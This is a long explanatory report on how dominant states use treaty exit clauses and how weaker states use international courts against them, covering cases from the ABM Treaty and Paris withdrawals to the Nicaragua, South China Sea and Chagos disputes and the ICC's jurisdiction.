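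Vagts expected a hegemon to escape treaties by claiming that circumstances had changed, but Article 62 makes this difficult. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. A state cannot use this argument to escape a boundary treaty, or when its own breach caused the change. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected the argument when Hungary used it to justify abandoning a dam project on the Danube, although the communist governments that had agreed to the project had since fallen.

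States that leave a treaty without a clear right to do so sometimes have to back down. In 1997 North Korea tried to withdraw from the main treaty on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that every other member would have to consent, and North Korea submitted its next report under the treaty in 2000. The Soviet Union left the World Health Organization, whose constitution also has no exit clause, in 1949. Helfer explains that states which left international organisations in this way soon returned, accepted that they had remained members but stopped taking part, and paid some of the dues for their absence. But when the United States left a protocol on consular disputes in 2005, it claimed that its withdrawal took effect immediately.

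### Exit as insurance

Helfer argues that exit clauses can make treaties stronger, because governments will promise more if they can leave when an agreement turns out badly. Suppose a government considering a ten-year treaty sees a three-in-four chance of gaining 2 units a year and a one-in-four chance of losing 8 a year. If it cannot leave, the treaty's expected value is 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 80 = −5, so it refuses to sign. If it can leave on one year's notice, it loses 8 only once in the bad case. The expected value is then 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 8 = 13, so it signs.

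The government's partners would prefer a longer notice period because they may hesitate to spend money on a treaty that a member could soon leave. With five years' notice, the treaty in this example would still be worth 5 to the government. Negotiators therefore have to make leaving hard enough to discourage opportunism but easy enough that states will join.

This argument helps explain why some deep arms treaties had little enforcement, a puzzle for Downs and colleagues. The superpowers may have accepted the ABM Treaty's ban on nationwide missile defences and the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) partly because they could leave either on six months' notice. But if governments wanted insurance most where the stakes were highest, nearly all security agreements should have exit clauses. In the sample of 142, more than half of the security agreements had no exit clauses, while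 almost all the human rights agreements had them.

Exit clauses can also give a strong state bargaining power. When the WTO replaced the GATT in the mid-1990s, the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old agreement. Developing countries then had to accept the whole new package or lose their trading rights with the two largest markets. A small country's threat to leave would not have put similar pressure on the others.

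### How often states leave

Withdrawals are uncommon. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) found 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements registered with the UN between 1945 and 2004. Only 191 of the agreements had ever had a member withdraw. Helfer also disputes scholars' tendency to treat keeping and breaking a treaty as a state's only choices.

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. They found no increase in recent years. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, or when their power was declining and they expected to have less influence later. Populism and nationalism did not consistently predict withdrawal, and neither did an organisation's authority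 over its members.

States often use exit as a negotiating tactic. By one calculation, they carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave, and about half of those that do leave eventually return. In 2018, for instance, President Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. He cancelled the withdrawal after the other members agreed to terms that lowered American costs.

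Leaving a treaty can damage a state's relations with the remaining members. The political scientist Averell Schmidt found that those members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the departing state over the next seven years. This is an average across many countries, so a dominant power might lose less. A dominant power's departure can also do more harm to the organisation it leaves. After Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight other countries followed within five years, though they may simply have shared its complaints.

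### The Paris Agreement

Article 28 of the 2015 Paris climate agreement prevents a state from giving notice of withdrawal during its first three years as a member. Withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. Together, the two periods last four years, the length of an American presidential term.

| | First US withdrawal | Second US withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement took effect for the US | 4 November 2016 | 19 February 2021 |
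| Earliest date for notice | 4 November 2019 | 19 February 2024 |
| President announced withdrawal | 1 June 2017 | 20 January 2025 |
| US gave formal notice | 4 November 2019 | 27 January 2025 |
| Withdrawal took effect | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 |

In August 2017 the United States told the UN that it would give notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement "as soon as it is eligible to do so" (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2017). It gave notice on the first possible day. As Tandon (2019) pointed out at the time, this meant leaving one day after the next presidential election. Trump lost, and President Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office.

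The United States was therefore outside the agreement for only 107 days. If the agreement had required only a year's notice, Trump could have taken the country out in June 2018, and it would have been absent for more than two and a half years. But the waiting period did not preserve American climate policy. Trump stopped carrying out the American emissions target as soon as he announced the withdrawal, and the agreement does not legally require members to meet their targets.

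The second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took about a year because the lock-in period had expired. Trump gave notice a week after returning to office, so the withdrawal took effect before the next presidential election. *United States of America*, a page on the website of the UN climate body (UNFCCC), confirms that the country left on 27 January 2026.

A month later the United States also gave notice that it was leaving the UN's 1992 climate convention, on which the Paris Agreement is based. No other country had announced its withdrawal before, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026). Leaving the convention also means leaving Paris, so Trump could have used this route in 2017 to escape the lock-in, but he chose to wait. It also makes it harder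 for a later president to rejoin Paris, because only members of the convention can join the agreement. American lawyers disagree about whether rejoining the convention would require a new Senate vote.

### Arms control

The end of the ABM Treaty is better evidence that a rule constrained a dominant power. President George W. Bush wanted defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran. In October 2001 the Pentagon postponed several tracking tests that might have violated the treaty. Bush gave notice in December, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Two days later, work began on interceptor silos in Alaska.

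Russia called the American decision to withdraw from the ABM Treaty a mistake but signed a new treaty on warhead numbers with the United States in May 2002. The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. President Putin later cited the American withdrawal as a reason for developing new nuclear weapons.

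The United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a missile with a prohibited range. Its NATO allies supported the charge, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build such missiles. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations because of the alleged breach and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended the treaty too. Although the United States claimed it was already free of its obligations, it waited until 18 August, sixteen days after the treaty ended, to test a missile the treaty had banned. Technical preparation may partly explain the delay. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles first, but in August 2025 it said it no longer felt bound by that promise.

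In May 2020 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, under which members may fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. It said Russia had unlawfully restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia. The withdrawal took effect that November, and Russia left in December 2021. Most European countries and Canada stayed in but lost their right under the treaty to fly over Russia.

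Russia also withdrew its ratification of the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests in November 2023. Putin said he was matching the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. The treaty has not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so, so Russia gave up a commitment that had never fully applied. It kept its signature and said it would not test unless the United States did. In late 2025 Trump called for American testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and Putin asked officials to prepare proposals for possible Russian tests.

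New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ended without either side withdrawing. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and could be extended only once, for up to five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits. Putin later offered to observe them for a year after the treaty ended if Washington did the same, but Trump called for a new and better treaty. New START expired on 5 February 2026. A week later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. That promise is hard to check because the treaty's inspections and data exchanges have ended.

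### Leaving organisations

In July 2020, Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the WHO, accusing it of mishandling the COVID-19 pandemic and deferring to China. Biden cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect. Trump tried again in January 2025, and the United States left on 22 January 2026.

When Congress approved American membership of the World Health Organization in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided that the country paid what it owed for the current financial year. The United States gave a year's notice, but stopped funding the organisation and recalled its staff at the start of that year. It left about $260 million in dues unpaid, and officials denied that it had to pay before leaving. Meanwhile, the other members adopted an agreement on pandemics, which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think might have been impossible if the United States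 had taken part in the negotiations.

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 more bodies, 31 of them connected to the UN, including the International Law Commission. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them redundant, badly run or contrary to American interests, according to the American Society of International Law. The list is less sweeping than it looks, because the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found only a handful of them on it. Some of the listed bodies, such as the UN University, have no member states. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), therefore defines withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits.

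Trump did not withdraw the United States from the UN itself, where it has a veto, or from the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes. The United States is also due to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, on 31 December 2026. It has left and rejoined twice, so this withdrawal may not be permanent either.

Russia left the European human rights system under pressure. The Council of Europe, which oversees the system, suspended Russia the day after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. On 15 March Russia announced that it was leaving and accused Western governments of using the Council against it. The Council expelled it the next day. Russia remained bound by the European Convention on Human Rights until 16 September, but in June it passed a law to stop enforcing the European Court's new judgments.

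### What notice achieves

A formal exit may suggest that a treaty was restraining the state, since a government has little reason to leave a treaty it can comfortably ignore. A comparison of the state's conduct just before and just after the exit took effect can help test this. Under the ABM Treaty, the United States delayed tests and construction it wanted to carry out, then began building almost immediately after its withdrawal took effect. Its climate policy and its dealings with the WHO changed when Trump announced the withdrawals, before they took effect. Those exits may have mattered more as messages to voters and other governments than as an escape from legal limits.

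The ABM Treaty had lasted nearly thirty years when Bush decided to leave it, though a sceptic can reply that it bound the United States for only six months after that. The Reagan administration could have used the same exit clause instead of accepting Congress's stricter reading of the treaty. A government that uses an exit clause has to announce and defend its decision in public, which some presidents would rather avoid. According to the United States and its allies, Russia secretly cheated on the INF Treaty instead of leaving it.

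Notice periods restrain a government most when it might lose office before the period ends. Biden could cancel the first US withdrawal from the WHO because the notice period had not expired. A president who gives notice early in a term can easily outlast a one-year period, and a leader such as Putin, who faces no serious electoral challenge, has even less reason to worry about a successor.

A delay before treaty obligations end can still protect other people's legal claims. Because Russia remained bound by the European Convention on Human Rights until September 2022, the European Court of Human Rights could rule on nearly seven months of its conduct during the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In July 2025 the Court found Russia responsible for widespread abuses there, although Russia had already said it would not comply.

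## Can weaker states use law to resist a dominant power?

Ukraine and the Netherlands won their case against Russia at the European Court of Human Rights, but the ruling did not change how Russia fought. Governments still bring such cases because other governments may cite a ruling, later courts may build on it, and critics inside the losing state may use it against their leaders.

### The available strategies

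International courts need the defendant's consent, so a weaker state that wants to sue often has to find that consent in an old treaty. Members of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, for example, agreed when they joined that other members could take them to arbitration over many kinds of dispute. Judges can issue interim orders, called provisional measures, within weeks of filing, and the International Court of Justice confirmed in 2001 that its own are binding.

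A majority in the UN General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion without the dominant power's consent. The opinion is not binding, but it shows other courts and international organisations what the judges think the law requires. In 2023 the Pacific island state of Vanuatu led a campaign that persuaded the Assembly to ask about climate change. The Court replied in July 2025 that customary law obliges states, including those outside the climate treaties, to prevent significant harm to the climate. On that view, the United States still has climate obligations after leaving the Paris Agreement.

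States also turn to the Assembly after a veto in the Security Council, as they did over Suez and Ukraine. Since April 2022 the Assembly has had a standing rule to debate every veto, normally within ten working days. In 2022 it suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council and later voted 94 to 14 that Russia should pay for the damage in Ukraine. Ukraine's supporters then opened a register of claims, and in December 2025 about 35 of them signed a convention to create a commission that would assess the claims. They haven't settled where the money will come from.

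States can also write a treaty without the dominant powers and hope that it still influences them. Canada and other governments did this with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. The United States never joined, but it has hardly used such mines since 1991. It also fought few wars in which it needed them, so it is uncertain how much the treaty contributed to this restraint. In 2024 the United States supplied anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and by early 2026 five European countries that border Russia had left the treaty.

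A weaker state can also sue the countries that help a dominant power. In July 1986 Nicaragua sued Honduras and Costa Rica at the International Court of Justice, accusing them of letting American-backed rebels operate from their territory. It dropped both cases as the region's governments made peace. Alain Pellet, one of Nicaragua's lawyers, describes the Court as part of the country's foreign legal policy. But the Court will not decide a case if it would first have to judge the conduct of a state that is not a party. In 1995 it refused to rule on Portugal's complaint against Australia over East Timor because it would first have had to decide whether Indonesia had a right to be there.

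### Allison's claim

The American political scientist Graham Allison (2016) argued in *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers, Will Ignore an International Legal Verdict* that no permanent member of the Security Council had ever accepted an international court's ruling that it believed infringed its sovereignty or national security. He concluded that such courts are only for small powers, except when a great power finds them useful.

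The Singaporean diplomat Tommy Koh disagreed in *The great powers and the rule of law* (2016), pointing out that France had accepted a 1953 judgment that gave Britain sovereignty over the Minquiers and Ecrehos, two groups of islets in the English Channel that France also claimed. But both countries had agreed to let the Court decide, the islets had little value, and the winner was another permanent member of the UN Security Council. Koh also listed cases in which France and Russia followed rulings on how much money they could demand before releasing a detained fishing boat, but neither country had much reason to resist those rulings.

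A better test is a case that a weaker state brings against an unwilling great power over something important. Even then, if the great power complies, the words "in their view" allow Allison to reply that it never thought its security was at stake. To avoid this, we have to judge the stakes by what the government said and did before the ruling.

### Nicaragua

In the early 1980s the United States armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and secretly mined Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice on 9 April 1984. Three days earlier, the United States had tried to exclude Central American disputes from its standing acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. But it had promised to give six months' notice of any such change, and the judges held it to that promise.

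In May the Court ordered the United States to stop any mining. The mining had apparently ended by then, and a month earlier the US Senate had voted 84 to 12 against paying for it. Congress's anger therefore explains the end of the mining better than the Court's order does.

The United States challenged the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction and lost. It withdrew from the proceedings in January 1985, according to the Court's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*. That October it ended its general acceptance of the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, though it could still be sued under particular treaties. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, called the acceptance a failed experiment and complained that few newly independent states had accepted compulsory jurisdiction and that the Soviet Union never had. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rejects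 ‘Compulsory’ World Court Jurisdiction* (1985) noted that only 45 countries still accepted it, and that Britain was the only permanent member of the Security Council among them.

On 27 June 1986 the judges rejected the American claim of collective self-defence by twelve votes to three. They held that the United States had unlawfully used force and intervened in Nicaragua, and that it owed reparation. Two days earlier the House of Representatives had approved $100 million for the contras, and the funding became law in October despite the judgment.

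Nicaragua asked the Security Council to enforce the ruling. In July and October 1986, the United States vetoed resolutions calling for compliance. Allison counts six such vetoes, apparently including earlier votes on the conflict. *Nicaragua Shall Not Be the Patrimony of Imperialists* reports that lawyers quickly objected that the veto let the losing party judge its own case. The General Assembly also called for compliance, by 94 votes to 3, but did not secure it.

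American support for the contras declined after the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, which had helped fund them, and after Central American presidents agreed on a peace plan in 1987. The judgment gave American opponents of the policy another argument, but there is little sign that it changed many votes in Congress.

In 1990 Nicaraguans elected Violeta Chamorro, whom Washington had supported. Koh credits President George H. W. Bush with a later aid package of $500 million, but this was support for a friendly government rather than compensation to the government that had sued. In September 1991 Nicaragua renounced its claim, and the International Court of Justice recorded that the United States welcomed the decision.

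### French nuclear tests

In May 1973, Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over its nuclear tests in the air above its Pacific territories. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and stayed away. In June the judges ordered it to avoid tests that dropped radioactive fallout on either country. France carried out another series of tests that summer, then ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, and tested again in the summer of 1974.

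In 1974 French leaders announced that the tests would move underground after that year's series. In December the Court decided that these public statements legally bound France, so there was nothing left to rule on. France never tested in the atmosphere again.

France had disobeyed the order but soon afterwards did what the claimants wanted. The lawsuit was only one of the pressures on it. New Zealand had sent frigates to the test zone, trade unions had boycotted French goods and ships, and French engineers had been preparing to test underground. The case may have influenced the timing, and it gave France a reason to promise publicly that the change was permanent. French testing continued underground until 1996.

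### The *Arctic Sunrise*

In September 2013 Russian forces seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-registered Greenpeace ship, after activists tried to climb an oil platform. Russia detained all 30 people on board. The Netherlands began arbitration, but Russia refused to take part. In November the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Russia to release the ship and everyone on it in return for a bond of €3.6 million.

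Russian courts had already begun granting bail to the detainees, who could leave the country after parliament passed an amnesty in December. Russia released the ship the following June. Koh notes that Russia attributed all of these steps to its own law. The amnesty also freed members of the protest group Pussy Riot shortly before Russia hosted the Winter Olympics, so concern about the country's image probably mattered at least as much as the tribunal.

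Russia's payment is harder to explain in this way. Arbitrators awarded the Netherlands about €5.4 million in 2017, and Russia at first refused to pay. In 2019 the two governments settled for €2.7 million. By then the Olympics were long over, and relations were poor because of Ukraine and the shooting down of a passenger jet carrying many Dutch citizens. Without the award, Russia would have had little reason to pay anything. Allison had cited the case in 2016 as an example of defiance, and the settlement made that example partly out of date. Still, the amount was trivial for Russia, which conceded no limit on its control of its oil platforms.

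### The Philippines and China

China took control of Scarborough Shoal, a fishing ground west of the main Philippine island, in 2012. The Philippines started arbitration in January 2013. China had excluded disputes over sea boundaries and historic title from arbitration, and no tribunal under the law of the sea convention can decide who owns an island. The Philippines therefore asked narrower questions, such as whether a particular reef could give its owner rights over the surrounding sea.

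On 12 July 2016 the tribunal ruled for the Philippines on almost every point. It found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources within the "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the South China Sea. It also found that none of the Spratly Islands was large enough to support a 200-mile zone, and that China had acted unlawfully by building on Mischief Reef and keeping Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal.

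China had refused to take part, and Fortune (2016) observed that China issued a detailed rebuttal immediately, which suggests that it expected to lose. Its ambassador in London called the decision a political farce, according to RUSI's *A Dispute about Legality, or a Political Onslaught?*. An essay in China-US Focus took the scale of China's campaign against the decision as evidence that Beijing cared about the result, because other countries' acceptance of its rise depended partly on whether they thought it would follow the rules.

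China kept its artificial islands and put missiles on some of them. In October 2016 it let Filipinos fish around Scarborough Shoal again, as the award required, but by then the new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, had set the award aside and visited Beijing in search of investment. When a later president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., insisted on the award, Chinese ships blocked the shoal with a floating barrier and fired water cannon at Philippine vessels. The earlier access therefore looks like a reward for Duterte's friendliness.

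Negotiations produced little. Talks on joint oil exploration collapsed in 2022. In June 2024 a Filipino sailor lost a thumb when Chinese coastguards rammed and boarded boats supplying a Philippine outpost at Second Thomas Shoal. The following month the two governments reached a provisional arrangement on supply missions but did not settle their legal dispute. In September 2025 China declared a nature reserve at Scarborough Shoal.

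A month after the award, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Hague Tribunal's South China Sea Ruling* said it was too early to judge the ruling's effects. In the ten years since, the ruling has not stopped China from doing anything important, but it has made China's claims harder to defend to other governments. The United States endorsed the tribunal's main findings in 2020, and India called on China to respect the award in 2023. The Philippines also gave American forces access to four more bases, though its fear of Chinese ships would probably have been reason enough without the ruling.

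### Mauritius and Britain

Britain separated the Chagos Islands from its colony of Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. It then removed the inhabitants so that the United States could build a base on the largest island, Diego Garcia.

Mauritius could not sue Britain over sovereignty of the Chagos Islands without Britain's consent, so it first challenged a marine reserve Britain had declared around them. In 2015 arbitrators found that Britain had failed to consult Mauritius properly. Allison wrote that Britain had disregarded the ruling, as shown by the fact that the reserve remained in place. Koh replied that the tribunal had not condemned the reserve itself.

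In 2017 the UN General Assembly voted 94 to 15 to ask the International Court of Justice about Britain's separation of the Chagos Islands from Mauritius. In February 2019 the Court advised that the separation was unlawful and that Britain must give up the islands as rapidly as possible. The Assembly then set a six-month deadline, which Britain ignored, saying the opinion was only advisory.

The opinion had effects anyway. In 2021 judges in a boundary case between Mauritius and the Maldives treated it as settling sovereignty in Mauritius's favour. The Universal Postal Union stopped recognising Britain's stamps for the territory. Britain opened negotiations in 2022, and its ministers later argued that a binding judgment against Britain could put the base at risk. Britain and Mauritius signed a treaty on 22 May 2025.

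Under the treaty, Mauritius would get sovereignty and Britain would keep control of Diego Garcia for 99 years, paying an average of £101 million a year. Britain would change the form of its control but keep what it most wanted, like a large state that leases a naval base instead of seizing one. The litigation explains the concession better than any other pressure does, since Mauritius had no military or economic hold over Britain.

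But Britain has not ratified the treaty. Britain's 1966 agreement with the United States assumes British sovereignty, and *What Next for the Chagos Islands?* (Frost, 2026) explains that both governments would have to exchange letters to amend it. The United States had supported the treaty, but in January 2026 Trump called it an act of great stupidity. *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (Institute for Security Studies, 2026) links this reversal to quarrels over Greenland and over Britain's refusal to let American forces use the island for offensive operations against Iran. Britain shelved its implementing bill in April, and in September its defence secretary, Wes Streeting, acknowledged that the treaty could not proceed without American support.

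The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026) reports that the British and Mauritian prime ministers agreed on 4 November 2026 to work on a shared plan by the end of the year. They gave no date for ratification, and Mauritius has threatened to sue over the delay. A lawsuit would again put pressure on Britain, although the obstacle is now in Washington.

### The 2022 order against Russia

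Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine sued it at the International Court of Justice under the Genocide Convention. Ukraine had no treaty that let it sue directly over aggression, so it argued that Russia had falsely accused it of genocide and used the accusation as a pretext for war. On 16 March 2022 the Court ordered Russia, by thirteen votes to two, to suspend its military operations immediately.

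Russia rejected the order the next day. About two weeks later it withdrew its troops from around Kyiv because Ukraine's army had stopped them, but it kept fighting elsewhere. In 2024 the judges decided that the convention did not give them jurisdiction over the invasion itself. They kept only the question of whether Ukraine had committed genocide in its eastern regions. The order helped governments that already opposed the war explain why, but it did not visibly restrain Russia.

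### What remains of Allison's claim

France's loss of the Channel islets contradicts the claim as Allison worded it, but a narrower version holds for these six disputes. In none of them did a permanent member promptly obey a ruling that it thought threatened its security. France (over fallout), Russia (over the *Arctic Sunrise*) and Britain (over Chagos) later moved towards what the claimant wanted, but France could keep its nuclear arsenal, Russia its oil platform and Britain its military base. Complying in the other disputes would have required China to give up control of disputed waters and Russia to abandon a war of conquest.

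Some of Allison's critics overstate how much law helps weaker states. The National Interest's *Can China Really Ignore International Law?* argues that small countries can eventually prevail. But Nicaragua waited five years for compensation and then gave up its claim, and the Philippines still faces Chinese ships at Scarborough Shoal.

The International Court of Justice's overall record is better than these disputes suggest. *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (Llamzon, 2008) examines the Court's final decisions since the Nicaragua case and disputes the common view that states tend to defy judgments in cases they had not clearly consented to. But many of the Court's cases concern borders between states of similar strength, which often want a third party to settle the dispute. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang,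 2026) warns that compliance is under growing pressure as states bring the Court disputes such as those over Gaza and Ukraine. It adds that the Security Council has never enforced one of the Court's judgments.

Great powers have also made themselves harder to sue by withdrawing or narrowing their consent to the Court's jurisdiction. Besides the French and American withdrawals, the United States ended a 1955 treaty with Iran in 2018, the same day the Court relied on it to order relief from some American sanctions. Britain narrowed its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in 2017, after the Marshall Islands had sued it over nuclear disarmament. These governments evidently wanted to avoid lawsuits even when they expected to ignore the rulings.

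### Middle powers since January 2026

Middle powers, countries with some influence but no hope of dominating, have tried since January 2026 to defend common rules without the United States. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them at Davos that month to act together because the old order would not return.

Weaker states had their clearest success over Greenland. When Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his demand for the island, European governments backed Denmark and discussed retaliating against American exports. He dropped the threat within days. The principle that countries may not take territory by force made it easier for the Europeans to unite. But financial markets had also fallen sharply, and Denmark's allies could threaten much more trade than Denmark could alone, so the law was at most part of the reason he backed down.

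On Venezuela, Chatham House's *President Trump may disregard international law* (2026) reports that some 125 neutral and non-aligned states supported South Africa when it defended the prohibition of force at the Security Council, and argues that a new coalition is forming across continents. Yet South Africa had abstained in March 2022 when the General Assembly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Germany, by contrast, condemned the invasion but avoided a legal judgment on the American attacks on Venezuela and Iran.

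The middle powers were most divided over Iran. Canada's first statement supported the American strikes, less than six weeks after Carney's speech. Some Europeans kept quiet for fear of losing American help for Ukraine. Just Security's *A Path For Middle Powers and a Rules-Based International Order* argues that such silence about a friend's violations invites accusations of double standards and gradually weakens the rule being broken. It proposes flexible alliances of small and medium-sized states built around a common set of rules, and a more active General Assembly.

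Weaker states face the sanctioners' dilemma here too, because a government that criticises Washington on its own may lose American trade or protection. They could spread that risk by taking a joint legal position, provided they apply it to their friends as well as their enemies, which they did not manage to do over Iran.

Iran resisted mainly by closing the Strait of Hormuz, and its hold over shipping is a simpler explanation than international law for why Washington negotiated the June agreement. In that agreement, both sides promised not to use force against each other and agreed to international supervision of Iran's enriched nuclear material. An essay in IPS Journal treats these terms as proof that military superiority cannot replace legal order, but the promise not to use force did not last.

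## Can leaders and officials of powerful states be tried?

The International Court of Justice rules on the conduct of states, so nobody goes to prison when a state loses a case. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. It opened in 2002 under a treaty called the Rome Statute and has 125 member states. Britain and France have joined, but China, Russia and the United States have not. The ICC has no police, so it depends on governments to arrest the people it charges.

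### Routes to jurisdiction

The ICC can try citizens of its member states wherever they commit a crime, and people of any nationality for crimes on a member's territory. A state outside the ICC can also accept its jurisdiction over particular events, as Ukraine did before it joined in 2025. The UN Security Council can refer a situation to the ICC even if no member state is involved.

The five permanent members of the Security Council have little to fear from its referrals to the International Criminal Court, because each can veto them. The Council has made only two, over Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011. The veto can also protect allies, as in 2014, when Russia and China blocked a referral of Syria that the other thirteen members supported.

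Citizens of a non-member, such as an American soldier in Afghanistan or a Russian one in Ukraine, can still face charges for what they do on a member's territory. The United States and Israel reject this and maintain that the ICC needs a Security Council referral to prosecute their nationals, according to JURIST, a legal news service. They argue that a treaty cannot bind a state that never joined it. The ICC's defenders reply that countries have always tried foreigners for crimes on their soil, and may hand that power to a court they create together. Some critics answer that Afghanistan had no such power to hand over, because it had promised to leave the prosecution of American troops to the United States. Defenders respond that Afghanistan still had the power, even though it had promised not to use it.

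Britain and France cannot make the American objection, but they have another protection, because the ICC may act only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to investigate genuinely. Its prosecutor found a reasonable basis to believe that British soldiers had committed war crimes against prisoners in Iraq, but she ended her examination in 2020 because she could not conclude that Britain had shielded the soldiers from justice.

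The ICC's jurisdiction is narrower for aggression, the crime of launching an illegal war. Without a Security Council referral, the court cannot try a non-member's citizens for it, even if their country invades a member. In July 2025 the members considered closing this gap but put off the decision until 2029.

### Personal and functional immunity

Personal immunity protects a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister from the criminal courts of other countries. It covers everything they do, including private acts, but ends when they leave office. Functional immunity covers only official acts, but it also protects lower officials and continues after an official leaves office.

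In 2000 a Belgian judge issued an arrest warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, over speeches that allegedly incited the killing of Tutsis. Congo sued Belgium at the International Court of Justice. In the *Arrest Warrant* judgment of February 2002, the judges held by thirteen votes to three that Belgium had violated his immunity. They found no exception to that immunity in customary law for war crimes or crimes against humanity.

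The judges added that immunity did not mean impunity. A minister's own country could prosecute him or waive his immunity. Once he left office, a foreign court could try him for acts committed before or after his term, or for private acts committed during it. Certain international criminal courts could try him even while he was in office.

This list leaves a difficulty, because a minister who orders torture usually does so officially. Britain's highest court had already faced the problem after police in London arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, in October 1998 at Spain's request. In March 1999 the judges decided by six to one that he had no immunity for torture. Britain, Spain and Chile had all joined the 1984 convention against torture, which defines it as a crime committed by officials, so a rule protecting officials would have defeated the convention. But the ruling covered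 only acts after late 1988, when all three were members, which removed most of the charges. The British government sent Pinochet home in 2000 because of his health, and he died without being convicted.

Article 27 of the Rome Statute removes immunity before the ICC, but Article 98 bars the court from requesting an arrest that would make a country violate another state's immunity. In 2019 ICC appeals judges ruled that Jordan should have arrested Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, because customary law gives heads of state no immunity before international courts. Many lawyers disagree with this reasoning, and their disagreement gives governments an argument for not arresting a powerful visitor.

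### Belgium's universal jurisdiction law

Under a 1993 law, Belgian courts could try war crimes wherever they happened and whoever committed them, a power known as universal jurisdiction. In 2001 a Belgian jury convicted four Rwandans over the 1994 genocide. Complaints followed against the Israeli prime minister, Ariel Sharon, and in 2003 against former President George H. W. Bush and Tommy Franks, the general who had led the invasion of Iraq.

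In June 2003 the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, threatened to withhold money for NATO's new headquarters in Brussels and questioned whether American officials could safely attend meetings there. By August Belgium had replaced its universal jurisdiction law with one that generally required the suspect or victim to have a link to the country. Spain similarly narrowed its law in 2014, after a judge sought the arrest of the former Chinese president Jiang Zemin over Tibet.

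Universal jurisdiction still works against people with weaker protectors. In 2022 a German court sentenced Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian colonel who had come to Germany as a refugee, to life in prison for crimes against humanity.

### American resistance to the ICC

President Clinton signed the Rome Statute in December 2000, but President Bush renounced the signature in 2002. That August Bush signed the American Service-Members' Protection Act, which restricted cooperation with the ICC and military aid to many of its members. The Act also authorised the president to use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans detained by the court. This power also covers officials of allies outside the ICC, including Israel.

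The United States also persuaded about 100 governments to sign agreements not to surrender Americans to the ICC. It cut military aid to some that refused, which also hurt its own security policy. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's secretary of state, compared the approach to "shooting ourselves in the foot", according to Justice in Conflict's *The International Criminal Court is facing an existential challenge* (2024). In 2008, Congress repealed the main restriction on military aid. The United States later voted to refer Libya to the ICC, and under President Biden it shared evidence about Russian crimes in Ukraine.

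The investigation in Afghanistan was the ICC's most direct challenge to the United States, because it covered alleged torture by American soldiers and intelligence officers.

| Date | American action | ICC decision on Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Revoked the prosecutor's visa | Judges refused to allow an investigation |
| March 2020 | | Appeals judges allowed it |
| June–September 2020 | Authorised sanctions, then imposed them on the prosecutor and a colleague | |
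| April 2021 | Biden lifted the sanctions | |
| September 2021 | | A new prosecutor set aside the American part |
| October 2026 | Imposed sanctions on the whole court | |
| November 2026 | | Judges formally closed the American part |

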